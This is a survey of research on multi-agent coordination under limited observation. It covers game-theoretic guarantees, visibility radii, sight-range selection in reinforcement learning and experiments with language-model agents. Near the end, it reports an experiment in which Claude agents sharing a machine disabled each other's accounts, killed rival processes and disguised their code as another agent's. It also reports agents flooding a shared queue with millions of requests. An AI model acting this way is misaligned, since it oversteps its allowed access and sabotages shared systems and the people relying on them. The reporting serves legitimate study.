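But being visible helps only if the others have a reason to make way. Grimsman and colleagues prove a more general bound that holds whenever each agent's utility is at least its marginal contribution and the utilities sum to no more than the team's total. The bound is again the larger of 1/(2 + k) and 1/n, whether the k agents are blind or isolated. One such utility rule splits a site's value equally among the agents there. Under this rule, an agent that sees a crowd at a valuable site may still join it, because a small share of that site can be worth more to it than all of a poor one.

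### One missing observation

Singh and Brown note that when all agents can see each other, a better utility rule than marginal contribution guarantees that the worst equilibrium of a covering game achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 0.63) of the best total. They prove that if even one agent cannot see one other agent, no rule can guarantee more than 1/2, however large the team.

A team of two drones can lose half its value when one can't see the other. Drone A can reach two sites worth 10 each, and drone B can reach only one of them. If A sees B, a suitable rule sends A to the other site. If A doesn't see B, the two sites look identical to A, so it may go to B's. The team then collects 10 instead of 20, and no rule could have prevented this because A has no information that would lead it to choose differently.

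A team that uses the marginal-contribution utility had a guarantee of only 1/2 to begin with, so it has nothing to lose here. Singh and Brown prove that it keeps the 1/2 as long as at least one agent in every pair can see the other. A team of ten has 90 one-way observation links, and it could lose 45 of them without any change in the guarantee if the right 45 remained. (Collins and colleagues can often remove more, because they look for the fewest links that one particular game needs.)

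With a badly chosen utility, losing a few links can do much more damage. Grimsman, Brown and Marden (2022), in *Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints*, sort agents into groups whose members see one another and the same outsiders. For the general class of utilities described above, the guarantee is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of groups. A team with full observation is a single group, so its guarantee is 1/2. In a team of four, removing three of the twelve links can leave every agent in its own group, which lowers the guarantee to 1/5. In that network, at least one agent in every pair still sees the other, so by Singh and Brown's result the marginal-contribution utility would keep the guarantee for a covering game at 1/2.

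Oddly, 1/5 is lower than the 1/4 that four agents are guaranteed when none of them sees anything. This is because the general conditions allow only one utility for an agent that sees nobody, the value of its own site. They allow more than one for an agent that sees some of the others, and the worst case includes badly chosen ones.

All of these numbers are for games in which a second visit to a site adds nothing. Singh and Brown also consider sites where j visitors produce value in proportion to j^d, for some d between 0 and 1. In a covering game, d is 0. If d is 0.75, fifteen blind drones that crowd onto a shared site worth 1 produce 15^0.75, or about 7.6. The best plan produces almost 15, so the drones lose about half, compared with more than nine tenths when d is 0.

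If each extra visitor adds more than the one before, as when robots have to lift something heavy together, the best achievable guarantee is the same with and without observation, but it can be low. If ten visitors are worth 100 times as much as one, the guarantee for a team of ten is 10/100 in both cases, because the agents may be scattered over ten separate sites where none of them gains by moving alone, even if they can see the others. Van Huyck's groups were stuck for a similar reason.

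### Losing sight of an agent that hardly matters

In a covering game, an agent that cannot see the others can waste its own trip, but it cannot reduce the value of another agent's site. *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (Brown, Borowski and Marden, 2017) studies games in which an agent can reduce the value of others' choices.

In their opening example, three players each choose A or B. With one choice of numbers, Player 1 earns 0.99 and the others earn 1 each when all three choose A. This is the best outcome and the only equilibrium. Now Player 1 loses sight of Player 2. She still knows what she could earn. If she and Player 3 both choose A, for example, she gets either 0.99 or 0, depending on Player 2. To compare her options, she has to replace each set of possible payoffs with a single number, which Brown and colleagues call a proxy payoff. Suppose she uses the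 highest payoff in each set:

| Player 1's choice | Proxy if Player 3 chooses A | Proxy if Player 3 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.03 |

B looks better in both columns, so Player 1 switches to B. Players 2 and 3 now earn nothing. Player 3 switches to B, which raises their payoffs to 0.01 each, and then Player 2 switches too, which raises them to 0.02. Nobody wants to switch again. The three players' combined payoff has dropped from 2.99 to 0.05. The result is the same whether the proxy is the lowest payoff, the average or the sum.

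In this example Player 2 mattered a lot to Player 1, who could earn 0.99 or nothing depending on his action. It would be reassuring if agents could safely lose sight of others who barely affect them. Brown and colleagues call Player 2 ε-inconsequential to Player 1 if changing his action alone can never change her payoff by more than ε. They restrict the analysis to potential games, in which a player who gains by changing action always raises the team's total by the same amount. Games with the marginal-contribution utility have this property.

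Even so, for any ε above zero there is a potential game in which losing sight of one ε-inconsequential player reduces the team's total to at most ε times its former value. This holds for every proxy that meets two mild conditions. Identical sets of possible payoffs must get the same proxy, and a set that beats another at every rank (worst against worst, next worst against next worst, and so on) must get a higher proxy.

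The construction works like a staircase. These are Player 1's payoffs for two of her actions at the top, with the step size set to 0.01:

| Player 1's action | Player 2 plays 0 | Player 2 plays 1 | Player 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.95 |

Player 2 is in fact playing 0, so action 0 is better for Player 1. But in order of size, the possible payoffs are 0.94, 0.97 and 1.00 for action 0, and 0.95, 0.98 and 1.01 for action 1. Action 1 wins at every rank, so any acceptable proxy favours it. The slide then goes as follows:

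1. Player 1 switches to action 1, and the team's total falls from 1.00 to 0.98.
2. Player 3, who sees everything, can raise the total to 0.99 by moving to the next level of the game, and does so.
3. The new level has the same structure with the totals 0.01 lower, so Player 1 switches again and the total falls to 0.97.
4. Player 3 moves to the next level, and so on.

Every move by Player 3 is a real improvement, but each round leaves the team 0.01 worse off. After 92 changes of level, the total is 0.06 and stays there. Player 2 could never have changed Player 1's payoff by more than 0.06. The damage comes from many small mistakes in the same direction, each followed by a sensible reaction from a player who can see. Making the steps smaller would only increase their number.

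Brown and colleagues also let the players occasionally choose at random, with better actions more likely. In a potential game with full observation, a small amount of this randomness leads the players to the best outcome in the long run, but it doesn't help in the staircase game.

### Limits on the harm

A long staircase needs many actions, and Brown and colleagues show that the harm is limited in a small game if the players use this kind of noisy choice and the proxy lies between the lowest and highest possible payoffs. If the best total is 1 and the game has m possible combinations of actions, the players' long-run total is at least 1 − 8ε(m − 1) as the noise becomes small. Three players with two actions each have 8 combinations, so for ε = 0.001 the total is at least 0.944. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 combinations, and for the same ε the bound is below zero, so it no longer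 guarantees anything.

It also helps if all players have the same payoff. If Player 1 assumes that the hidden Player 2 will do whatever is best for her, he has good reason to do it, because he shares her payoff and can see her. The best plan then remains an equilibrium, and no new equilibria appear. But the game may already have had bad equilibria, and Brown and colleagues give an example in which noisy choice leads to an outcome close to zero.

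Surprisingly, such a team can do better if none of the other players can see the inconsequential player. When they all use the optimistic proxy, the long-run total is within ε of the best. The others then share any misjudgment Player 1 makes about her options, so there is no Player 3 who can see the inconsequential player and whose reactions lower the team's total further. Brown and colleagues say this needs more study before anyone designs a system around it.

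Every potential game with three or more players and a single equilibrium has a safe proxy, but calculating it may require knowing how the team's total depends on everyone's actions, and Player 1 can't necessarily work that out from her own payoffs. The players in these models also have no memory. In the three-player example, Player 1's payoff collapses after she switches to B, and a player who could learn from that might switch back.

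### How typical is the worst case?

Each of these bounds describes the worst equilibrium of the worst game in a large family, and the games that reach it depend on finely balanced values. In the example with ten blind drones, the private sites were worth 0.95 and the team collected about 10% of the best total. If they were worth 1.05, every blind drone would go to its own site and the team would collect 100%. If the private sites instead had random values spread evenly between 0 and 2, a simple calculation shows that the blind drones would collect about 8.5 on average, while the best plan would collect about 10.8. They would lose about a fifth of the total, compared with nine tenths in the original example.

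*The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* (2021) makes this point about the guarantee for blind agents and suggests that teams could exploit it. A simulation by Grimsman and colleagues shows how, using the ten-drone game but letting the tenth drone see any drone that isn't isolated and making its private site worth only 0.05. When the drones almost always chose what looked best to them, the total was 1.00 if the other nine were isolated and 1.05 if they were blind, out of a possible 9.55. The average total rose as their choices became more random. If each drone tossed a coin between its two sites, they would collect about 5.3 on average. The equilibrium is one of the worst possible outcomes for the team, and it persists only because the drones so consistently choose what looks best to them.

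Who can see whom also affects how well agents do in games that weren't designed as worst cases. Gharesifard and Smith simulated 50 agents that took turns choosing one of three randomly placed disks to cover as much of a square as possible. They used 100 random observation networks, from very sparse to nearly complete, and calculated an upper limit on each network's worst-case guarantee from its pattern of links alone. The area covered rose with this limit (rank correlation 0.92). The worst-case analysis was therefore a good guide to which networks work better, but it doesn't predict how much a typical team will lose.

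The bounds can also be too optimistic. In a covering game, two drones that visit the same site waste only one trip, because the model leaves out collisions. A team whose members can damage each other may lose much more than the bounds allow.

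## How far does an agent need to see?

Covering games also leave out distance, because an agent either observes another or doesn't. Robots and vehicles usually see only what is within a certain range, and anything outside it takes time to reach them. *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP* (DeWeese and Qu, 2024) uses these facts to calculate how much a limited range can reduce a team's performance.

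### Time to react

Their model has two distances and a speed limit:

- Agents affect each other's rewards only within the dependence radius, R. For example, there may be a penalty for a near miss or a bonus for flying in formation.
- Agents see each other within the visibility radius, V, which is larger than R.
- No agent moves more than 1 unit per step.

Agents that see each other share their positions and plan together. Sharing works along a chain, so if A sees B and B sees C, all three form one group even if A and C cannot see each other.

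Suppose R is 20 and V is 30. An agent out of view is more than 30 units away. If it and an agent in the group head straight for each other, the gap shrinks by 2 units per step, so after five steps they are still more than 20 units apart. In general, no agent outside the group can affect it for c = (V − R)/2 steps, rounded down, so the group loses nothing by ignoring outside agents during those steps.

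Any loss comes later, and later rewards count for less. The model multiplies a reward that is t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. One of DeWeese and Qu's policies plans c steps ahead, takes the first step and then plans again. Compared with the best plan under full observation, it loses at most

2γ^(c+1) × r / (1 − γ)

where r is the largest reward or penalty the team can receive in one step. Every 2 units of extra visibility add a step to the buffer and multiply this bound by γ, so the bound shrinks exponentially. (DeWeese and Qu summarise the result as a loss on the order of γ^V, but a unit of visibility adds only half a step, so the bound shrinks roughly as γ^(V/2).) They also construct a problem in which every policy with the same limited view loses at least γ^(c+2) × r / (2(1 − γ)). No general guarantee can therefore be better than theirs by more than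 a factor of 4/γ, or about 4.4 if γ is 0.9.

How far an agent needs to see depends on how heavily the agents weight future rewards. Halving the bound takes about 13 more units of visibility when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and about 138 when it is 0.99.

In one of DeWeese and Qu's simulations, two agents start on opposite sides of a target, 24 and 25 units from it. An agent earns 100 for reaching the target and then leaves the game. Each agent loses 500 for every step the two spend within 20 units of each other, and 2 for every step it takes away from the target. With full observation, the farther agent lets the nearer one go ahead, and together they earn 8.85 after discounting. The table shows what they earn with limited visibility when each group follows the plan that would be best if no agents outside the group existed.

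| Visibility radius | Total reward | Loss compared with full observation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.74 | 2.11 |
| 35 | 8.26 | 0.59 |
| 45 | 8.85 | 0 |

With a radius of 25, the agents notice each other so late that they have to backtrack, but they still do far better than the theory guarantees. The bound on this policy's loss has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) and exceeds 100,000 at this radius.

### Penalty jittering

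A guarantee that improves with visibility is little help to a robot whose sensor has a short, fixed range. Such a robot can get stuck in a loop that DeWeese and Qu call penalty jittering. In their 2025 paper, DeWeese and Qu demonstrate it on a row of squares. An agent earns 200 per step in the leftmost square and 50 per step in the rightmost one, and there is a penalty of 500 for sharing a square. Agents see only one square in each direction. The first agent is already in the leftmost square, and the second starts two squares to its right. Both always follow the best plan for the agents they can see:

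1. The second agent sees nobody, so it heads for the square worth 200.
2. After one step, it sees the first agent there. The best plan for the two of them is for the second agent to go to the far end, so it turns around.
3. After one step back, the first agent is out of view. The second agent has no memory of it and plans as if it were alone.
4. It heads for the square worth 200 again, and the loop repeats forever.

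The pair earn 2,000 in total after discounting, all of it from the first agent. With full observation they would earn 2,405.

The loop depends on the penalty, which drives the second agent away from a place it would otherwise want to reach. If agents gain from being close together, forgetting each other causes a different failure. In another simulation, two agents walk up an aisle and earn a reward whenever they are side by side. They can also collect rewards at the edges. The best plan is to separate, collect those rewards and rejoin. Agents without memory separate and never rejoin, which earns them 202 instead of 464.

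Jittering can also be much more harmful than standing still. When DeWeese and Qu reduced the visibility radius in the target simulation to 20.5, the agents could not see each other until they were too close. They repeatedly backed off, forgot each other and came too close again, for a total of −1,088.

### Remembering agents that are out of view

The 2025 paper's remedy is to let agents reason about others within a "thinking radius" that is larger than the visibility radius. DeWeese and Qu call the resulting plans Extended Cutoff policies, because the planning treats agents that move beyond this larger radius as cut off from each other for good. In the version with memory, each agent keeps an estimate of where the others are now. At every step:

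1. The agents in a group pool their estimates, using the most recent sighting of each absent agent.
2. They plan as though the absent agents within the thinking radius were where they estimate them to be.
3. They assume that the absent agents follow the same plan, and update each estimate to the most likely next position.

On the row of squares, a thinking radius of 1 or 2 changes nothing. With a radius of 3, the total rises only to 2,070. The second agent remembers the first long enough to reach the far end, but there it is four squares away, so it forgets and walks back. It ends up in the rewarding square once every six steps. With a radius of 4 it stays there, and the total is 2,328. This is still below 2,405 because the second agent has to start by walking up to the first to discover it, and so reaches the far end two steps late.

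Memory doesn't help an agent avoid something it has never seen. In the target simulation with the reduced radius, memory improves the total from −1,088 to only −202, because the agents still come too close once before they know about each other. The guarantee for these policies also depends on the actual visibility radius, and a larger thinking radius doesn't fundamentally improve that guarantee. But if all agents start within view and nothing in the environment is random, their predictions can be exactly right. DeWeese and Qu prove that the agents' total reward then approaches the best possible under full observation as the thinking radius and the planning horizon grow. The two agents in the aisle meet these conditions, and a thinking radius of 3 is enough for them to earn the full 464.

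In a larger simulation, 100 agents walked through a series of rooms, each heading for a randomly chosen exit, with a visibility radius of 3 and a thinking radius of 5. They reached 7,705 exits in 1,000 steps without a collision, which suggests that the method also works for crowds. The agents used exact plans only in groups of up to three and a partly random rule of thumb in larger groups, which made up less than 1% of the total.

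A remembered estimate can also mislead. In an example that DeWeese and Qu designed to defeat their own method, two agents separate and then meet again in the middle. While they are apart, the left agent randomly becomes type 2 (51% probability) or type 3 (49%), and the right agent chooses its type. A type 3 agent earns 2 per step in the middle. If the types match, both agents earn another 10 per step.

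An agent with no memory of its partner chooses type 3. An agent with memory predicts the most likely outcome, type 2, and chooses type 2 to match it. This raises the chance of a match by only two percentage points, which is worth 0.4 per step to the pair, but gives up a guaranteed 2 per step. The pair earn 81.50 with memory and 93.17 without it, compared with 160.09 under full observation. Memory hurts here because the agent treats a 51% guess as a fact. DeWeese and Qu suggest dropping estimates when confidence in them is low, and an agent that weighed both possibilities would also choose type 3.

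Estimates can be wrong even without randomness. In another example, the right agent meets a third agent that the left agent has never seen, and the right agent has to change its type to avoid a penalty. The left agent still expects it to follow the original plan, so their types don't match when they meet. With memory, the pair earn nothing, compared with 2.70 without memory and 95.66 with full observation.

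### When learning agents see more

The agents in all these examples were given the rules of their world and a plan calculated from them. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents instead learn by trial and error which actions lead to reward. If their view is too small, they miss what they need, but if it is too large, they learn badly. Researchers call this the sight range dilemma. *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Wu and Wu, 2025) reports that Cong Guan and colleagues found an example in 2022 at a simulated traffic junction, where agents did better with a limited view than with either a very small or a full one.

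Liao and colleagues tested the dilemma in three environments:

- In level-based foraging, agents on a grid collect food, and some items require several agents to pick them up together. The score is the share of the food that they collect.
- In a simulated warehouse, robots fetch shelves, deliver them and put them back. The score is the number of deliveries.
- In battles from the video game StarCraft II, each agent controls one unit, and the score is the share of battles won against the game's built-in opponent.

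The agents learned with QMIX, a standard method in which each agent estimates the value of its own actions from what it sees. During training, a second neural network, the mixing network, combines these estimates into one for the whole team. After training, each agent acts on its own estimates.

As an alternative to a fixed view, Liao and colleagues propose dynamic sight range selection. Before each round of training, a controller chooses one sight range for all agents from a list. It picks the range with the highest value of

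average recent score + 2 × √(log(rounds counted) / times this range was used)

where both the average and the counts cover at most the last 5,000 rounds. The second term is large for ranges that the controller has rarely used, so it keeps testing them. After training, the agents use the range with the best average.

The table compares this method with fixed views on some of the tasks. Each result is an average over five training runs. In the foraging and warehouse tasks, a range of 6 means six cells in every direction. In the last column, the controller could choose any range on its list up to the one shown.

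| Task | Largest range | Fixed at that range | Chosen during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 4 agents, 2 food items | 6 | 0.972 | 0.957 |
| | 10 (whole grid) | 0.769 | 0.925 |
| Foraging, 4 agents, 4 food items | 6 | 0.277 | 0.772 |
| | 10 (whole grid) | 0.338 | 0.798 |
| Small warehouse, 2 robots | 3 | 5.8 | 11.9 |
| | 5 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| StarCraft, 10 units against 12 | 9 | 0.690 | 0.736 |
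| | 21 | 0.190 | 0.714 |
| StarCraft, 8 units against 8 | 9 | 0.854 | 0.854 |
| | 21 | 0.784 | 0.736 |

A fixed wide view hurts most in the battle of 10 units against 12, where the win rate falls from 69% to 19%. Dynamic selection prevents nearly all of that loss, but it makes no difference or does slightly worse in the evenly matched battle, and in a larger warehouse the robots delivered almost nothing with either method. The results also varied a lot between runs. The 11.9 deliveries in the small warehouse, for example, have a standard deviation of 6.5.

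In one foraging task, agents with a fixed viewing range of 2 were ahead after 2 million training steps, but they stopped improving, and agents with fixed ranges of 4 and 6 overtook them. The controller similarly chose small ranges early in training and larger ones later. In one warehouse task it settled on a range of 1, so the best range depends on the task as well as the stage of training.

### Useless information or a struggling learner?

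Liao and colleagues attribute the harm of a wide view to excessive and irrelevant information, but that can't be the full explanation. A team with a shared goal and a perfect planner never does worse with more information, because its agents can ignore whatever they don't need. If the extra information is irrelevant, a wider view brings no benefit, but it does harm only if the learner fails to ignore that information.

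One way to separate the two explanations is to keep the information the same and change how the learner receives it. If the learner is at fault, performance should change. Liao and colleagues report two experiments of this kind, both with eight StarCraft units. In their main experiments, the mixing network received all the agents' observations joined end to end. With this input, fixed sight ranges of 9, 15 and 21 led to win rates of 45%, 23% and 12% against nine enemy units. When the game instead supplied the mixing network with a single description of the whole battle, widening the view hurt performance less.

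In the other experiment, every agent could see the whole map, and Liao and colleagues varied how many agents' observations the mixing network received. The additional observations mostly repeated the same facts from another unit's position, yet the win rate fell significantly as their number rose. This is strong evidence that the learner handles repeated information badly, at least in QMIX's mixing network.

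Agents seem to cope better with a wide view if they first learn with a narrow one. In one StarCraft task, dynamic selection moved from a sight range of 6 to 12 and outperformed every fixed range in the comparison. In a foraging task, widening the range from 2 to 10 on a fixed schedule also beat a full view from the start, though performance dipped at each change and dynamic selection did better still.

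Liao and colleagues suggest that engineers could use the selected range to decide how far a robot's sensors should reach. But that range depends on the learning method as well as the task, so an engineer who chose shorter-range sensors because of it might remove information that a better learning method could have used.

The learner also affects how much agents lose when they see too little. *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to cook together in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. The agents put three onions in a pot, waited for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and delivered it. They had to learn 20 kitchens one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Each agent saw the whole kitchen in the standard version but only a small window of it in the restricted version. The window turned with the agent and ranged from 2 × 3 tiles in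 the smallest kitchens to 3 × 5 in the largest.

The restricted view led to fewer deliveries with each of three learning algorithms. Tomilin and colleagues then changed only the encoder, the part of the neural network that first processes what an agent sees. The original encoder turned the grid of tiles into a long list of numbers. They replaced it with a convolutional network, which scans the grid with small filters and so uses information about which tiles are next to each other. This recovered most of the lost deliveries, even though the agents saw no more than before.

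In medium-sized kitchens, agents with the restricted view and the new encoder delivered more than agents with a full view and the old one. The two groups used different encoders, so this doesn't show that seeing less is better. In the smallest kitchens, where Tomilin and colleagues did try the new encoder with a full view, it lowered performance for two of three methods and made little difference for the third. The best encoder therefore depends on how much the agents see, and a comparison that uses the same encoder for every view can exaggerate the effect of the view.

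In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) also changed the learner, using two level-based foraging tasks. They kept QMIX's mixing network but replaced the part that each agent uses to value its own actions. The new part condenses what an agent has seen and done into a small set of "concepts", and the agents scored higher than with ordinary QMIX. Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to how the new part represents each agent's experience. However, the new part also uses a summary of all the agents' concepts, even after training, so each agent receives some information about what its teammates have seen. The improvement may therefore come partly from this extra information and not only from better use of each agent's own observations.

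## Do language-model agents coordinate better when they can observe each other?

Agents that run on large language models, which are programs trained to predict text, can use information about a partner without thousands of practice rounds. Their developers describe the situation in words, and the model replies with its next action. Experimenters can tell an agent what its partner is doing by adding one line of text, so they can include or leave out each piece of information separately and see what changes.

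Szlatincsán and colleagues did this with their simulated human and robot, on 1,000 household tasks such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen. Both agents know the layout of the house but have to find the objects, and they can't talk to each other. The experiment has three options, each of which can be on or off:

- The agents can see each other's state. While they are in the same room, each receives the short descriptions of what the other is visibly doing, and also sees the objects in the other's view.
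- The agents can share object knowledge. When they are in the same room, they synchronise their records of where everything is. The records don't show which agent found or moved an object.
- The agents can be required to predict. Before choosing an action, each has to write down what its partner will do next.

The team ran all eight combinations with four language models: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V3.2, and a small and a large version of Llama 3.1. None of them was among the strongest models of 2026. The table shows the results without prediction for the most and least successful models. Wasted effort is the share of all actions that were unnecessary rearrangements, and time is in simulator steps.

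| Information | DeepSeek: success | Wasted effort | Time | Small Llama: success | Wasted effort | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 82.3% | 38.2% | 3,857 | 60.9% | 62.3% | 4,214 |
| Object knowledge | 82.2% | 34.8% | 2,951 | 54.3% | 69.6% | 4,914 |
| Partner's state | 83.6% | 28.1% | 3,112 | 58.8% | 58.5% | 4,022 |
| Both | 82.4% | 27.5% | 2,794 | 62.3% | 58.5% | 3,781 |

Seeing the partner's state reduced wasted effort for all four models, since an agent that sees its partner picking up an apple can avoid fetching it too. Sharing object knowledge mainly saved time by reducing the need to search, and it shortened tasks by 23% for DeepSeek and 25% for Gemini. Neither option had much effect on success. DeepSeek's gain of 1.3 points is small enough to be chance, since each combination was run only once.

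A task ends when both agents have finished, and the simulated human usually finishes last. Only the human can clean, fill or switch on objects, and it often has to wait for the robot to move them. The time saved came mostly from shortening the final period, when the robot had stopped and the human was still working.

The small Llama did worst when it shared object knowledge but couldn't see its partner. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that it failed to connect new or moved objects in its records with its partner's work, but they didn't test this directly. The option to see the partner's state also comes with a second view of the room, so some of its benefit may come from that view rather than from knowing what the partner is doing.

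For the two Llama models, the team also tried full observability, in which both agents always knew where every object was. When the agents had no descriptions of their partner, this cut the time by 43%. But the larger model's success rate was 76.9%, about the same as its best result with a limited view (77.5%). Agents that know where all the plates are can still both set out to fetch the same one, and most of the wasted effort remained, about 86% of it for the larger model and 94% for the smaller.

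### Why predicting the partner lowered success

Requiring agents to predict lowered their success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, which covered four models, each with four combinations of shared information. The drops ranged from 2.1 to 7.1 points. If prediction had no effect and the comparisons were independent, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 2,000 experiments. The exception was the small Llama with object knowledge alone, whose success rate rose by an amount that could easily be due to chance.

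Wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, so wrong predictions don't seem to have made the agents get in each other's way more often. Szlatincsán and colleagues think the agents instead left work for a partner who never did it. For example, an agent that predicts its partner will wash a cup moves on to something else, and if the prediction is wrong, the cup stays dirty. DeWeese and Qu's agents lost rewards in a similar way when they treated a 51% guess as certain.

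The predictions were often wrong. With a limited view, even the best predictor predicted the right type of next action only about 35% of the time under the strict scoring. DeepSeek's results fit the explanation well. As its agents received more information, the robot's predictions became more accurate and the loss from predicting fell from 7.1 points to 2.4. The pattern was weaker for Gemini and absent for the Llama models.

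Having to predict its partner's actions still lowered the larger Llama's performance under full observability, but by less (0.6 to 1.6 points), so partners being out of sight doesn't explain the whole drop. The format may explain part of it. Agents that had to predict also received a longer prompt listing the partner's possible actions, and because replies were limited to 250 tokens (words or parts of words), a prediction may have left less room for planning. The experiment is good evidence against making such models predict before every action, but weaker evidence about whether anticipation can help, because these models were poor at it.

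### Agents that do not know about each other

Unlike the household agents, the agents tested in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) did not know that they had partners. In one run, an agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and multiply the result by a number, C_A, that it didn't have. A second agent had to calculate C_A by adding up the digits of 659838, which gives 39, but it lacked the first agent's result. Two other agents had unrelated sums to do. All four shared one place for storing notes, although each agent's instructions described it as part of that agent's own workspace.

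All the agents checked the shared store, found it empty and saved their own results there. When the two partners checked again, each found the number it was missing, and both submitted the correct answer, 1,326. Both partners succeeded in 49 of 50 such runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment. With private stores, no pair succeeded in either version.

The instructions told the agents to check their workspace again before submitting. Without that clause, the number of runs in which an agent of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read another agent's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50, again in both versions. The agents still looked once at the start, when there was nothing to see. Some models saved their intermediate results in every run, but others rarely or never did, so their partners had little or nothing to find. Once another agent's entry was visible, though,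 agents read it in 493 of 501 runs. They could do all this without realising that another agent was there, because they could use a number called C_A to fill the gap in the task whoever wrote it.

Code written by two agents is harder to fit together. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues gave pairs of coding agents separate requests from different imaginary developers. In some tasks, the agents must change the same code in competing ways. For example, one must make a list sort ignore capitalization, and the other must add an option to sort it in descending order. In others, the agents' code must work through a shared interface, and it fails if one agent's function returns a list while the other's code expects a dictionary (a table of labelled values).

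All the requests were compatible in principle. Agents that worked at the same time each had their own copy of the code, and afterwards the experimenters tried three ways of combining the two versions. A pair succeeded if any of the three combined versions met both requests. The table gives success rates for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and the average for six setups with openly available models.

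| Arrangement | Opus 4.8: competing edits | Opus 4.8: shared interface | Open models: competing edits | Open models: shared interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Told that another agent exists | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Able to send messages | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| Told to agree on each change by message | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |
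| Messages, plus the partner's request | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |
| Two agents taking turns | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |

Knowing that another agent existed made no significant difference for Opus 4.8 and helped the open models little. This makes sense, because that knowledge alone doesn't tell an agent which lines of code to leave alone. Messages helped somewhat more but increased token use. Agents working at the same time improved most when each saw its partner's task. However, those agents were also told to solve both problems together, so part of the improvement may come from the broader assignment.

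Agents that took turns did about as well without being shown each other's requests. The second agent could read the first agent's finished code and build on it. Taking turns is practical with two agents but hardly with hundreds, since each would have to wait for every agent ahead of it.

Agents that also saw the history of who had changed what overwrote their predecessor's work in 30% of handovers, compared with 15% for agents that didn't see it. The transcripts suggest that agents with the history compared the other agent's edits with their own request and took them for mistakes. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same lines as part of the existing program and extended them. Szlatincsán and colleagues had suggested labelling shared information with its source, so that an agent could tell which changes were its partner's, but the coding agents did worse when they knew who had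 made a change without knowing why.

### Three agents and one program

Misreading another agent's work can also lead to open conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The program ran on a machine they could all access, and none of the agents knew about the others at first.

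During the four-hour experiment, the agents could notice one another's actions but not the instructions behind them. They quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

Anthropic ran 120 such episodes with each model. In some, one agent locked the others out, all but one gave up, or they all agreed to a truce, while other conflicts never ended. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never settled. Agents running on the Mythos models sometimes locked the others out first and later reversed it, so an episode that ended in a truce wasn't necessarily peaceful.

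Many of the truces followed the agents' recognition that the others weren't hostile but were following conflicting instructions. They removed their malicious code, left apologies in the shared files and asked for a human to decide. This suggests that learning the others' intentions helped, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect, because the agents were unaware of each other and also had goals that could not all be met. Separating the two causes would require rerunning the experiment once with agents that know about each other from the start, and once with unaware agents whose tasks are compatible. Mediratta and colleagues' unaware agents had compatible tasks, but they worked on separate copies of the code and so had no opportunity to sabotage each other.

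In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that tried up to 30 times per second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 of them. Each agent had a reason to try more often if the others did, and together they blocked the queue.

Copies of one model are especially prone to such collisions because they tend to make the same choice. When 30 agents came online at the same moment to build a game, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) called "mvp-game-loop". Such similarity would help Schelling's couple find each other in New York, but it hinders agents that need to divide up work, like the isolated drones that both fly to the better site.

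### Messages that agents do not read in time

Letting agents talk to each other may not improve coordination, because they may not talk or may not act on what they learn. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured these two steps separately in an experiment on group orders. In groups of 4, 8 or 16, each simulated user had an agent, and the agents jointly filled a food cart or booked a trip. One user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agents could message each other, and any of them could complete the order.

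In 94–99% of cases across four models, someone had sent that request to the agent that completed the order. But a message didn't enter the model's input until the agent's next turn, and this had happened by the time of the order in only 47–67% of cases. The final order respected the request 56–68% of the time when the message was in the agent's input, and 19–36% of the time when it wasn't.

These percentages don't prove that reading the message made the difference, because agents that order early may be careless in other ways too. Paliskara and colleagues therefore took episodes in which the request had been lost and ran them again, some of them with a rule that blocked an agent from ordering while it had unread messages. Failed episodes often succeed on a second attempt by luck, so the comparison needs episodes that were simply repeated:

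| Second attempt | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a designated leader can order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No ordering with unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

The rule only made the agents read what others had already sent, without adding a channel or new information. It worked much better than putting one agent in charge of ordering.

A system can also gather the information itself. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes Nerveplane, a program that regularly checks which files each coding agent has changed and notifies the agents affected by the change. They can therefore learn about a change even if the agent that made it forgets to announce it. Because a notification may arrive after an agent has already acted, Nerveplane also assigns agents separate areas of the code in advance.

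Agents may not need messages if their shared environment already records what they need to know. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' experiments, agents acting for urgent patients had to find appointments at a fully booked clinic. They could all read the calendar and shared patient notes. For four of the five models, teams without messaging did at least as well as teams with it. With Opus 5, teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without messaging and 69.5% with it.

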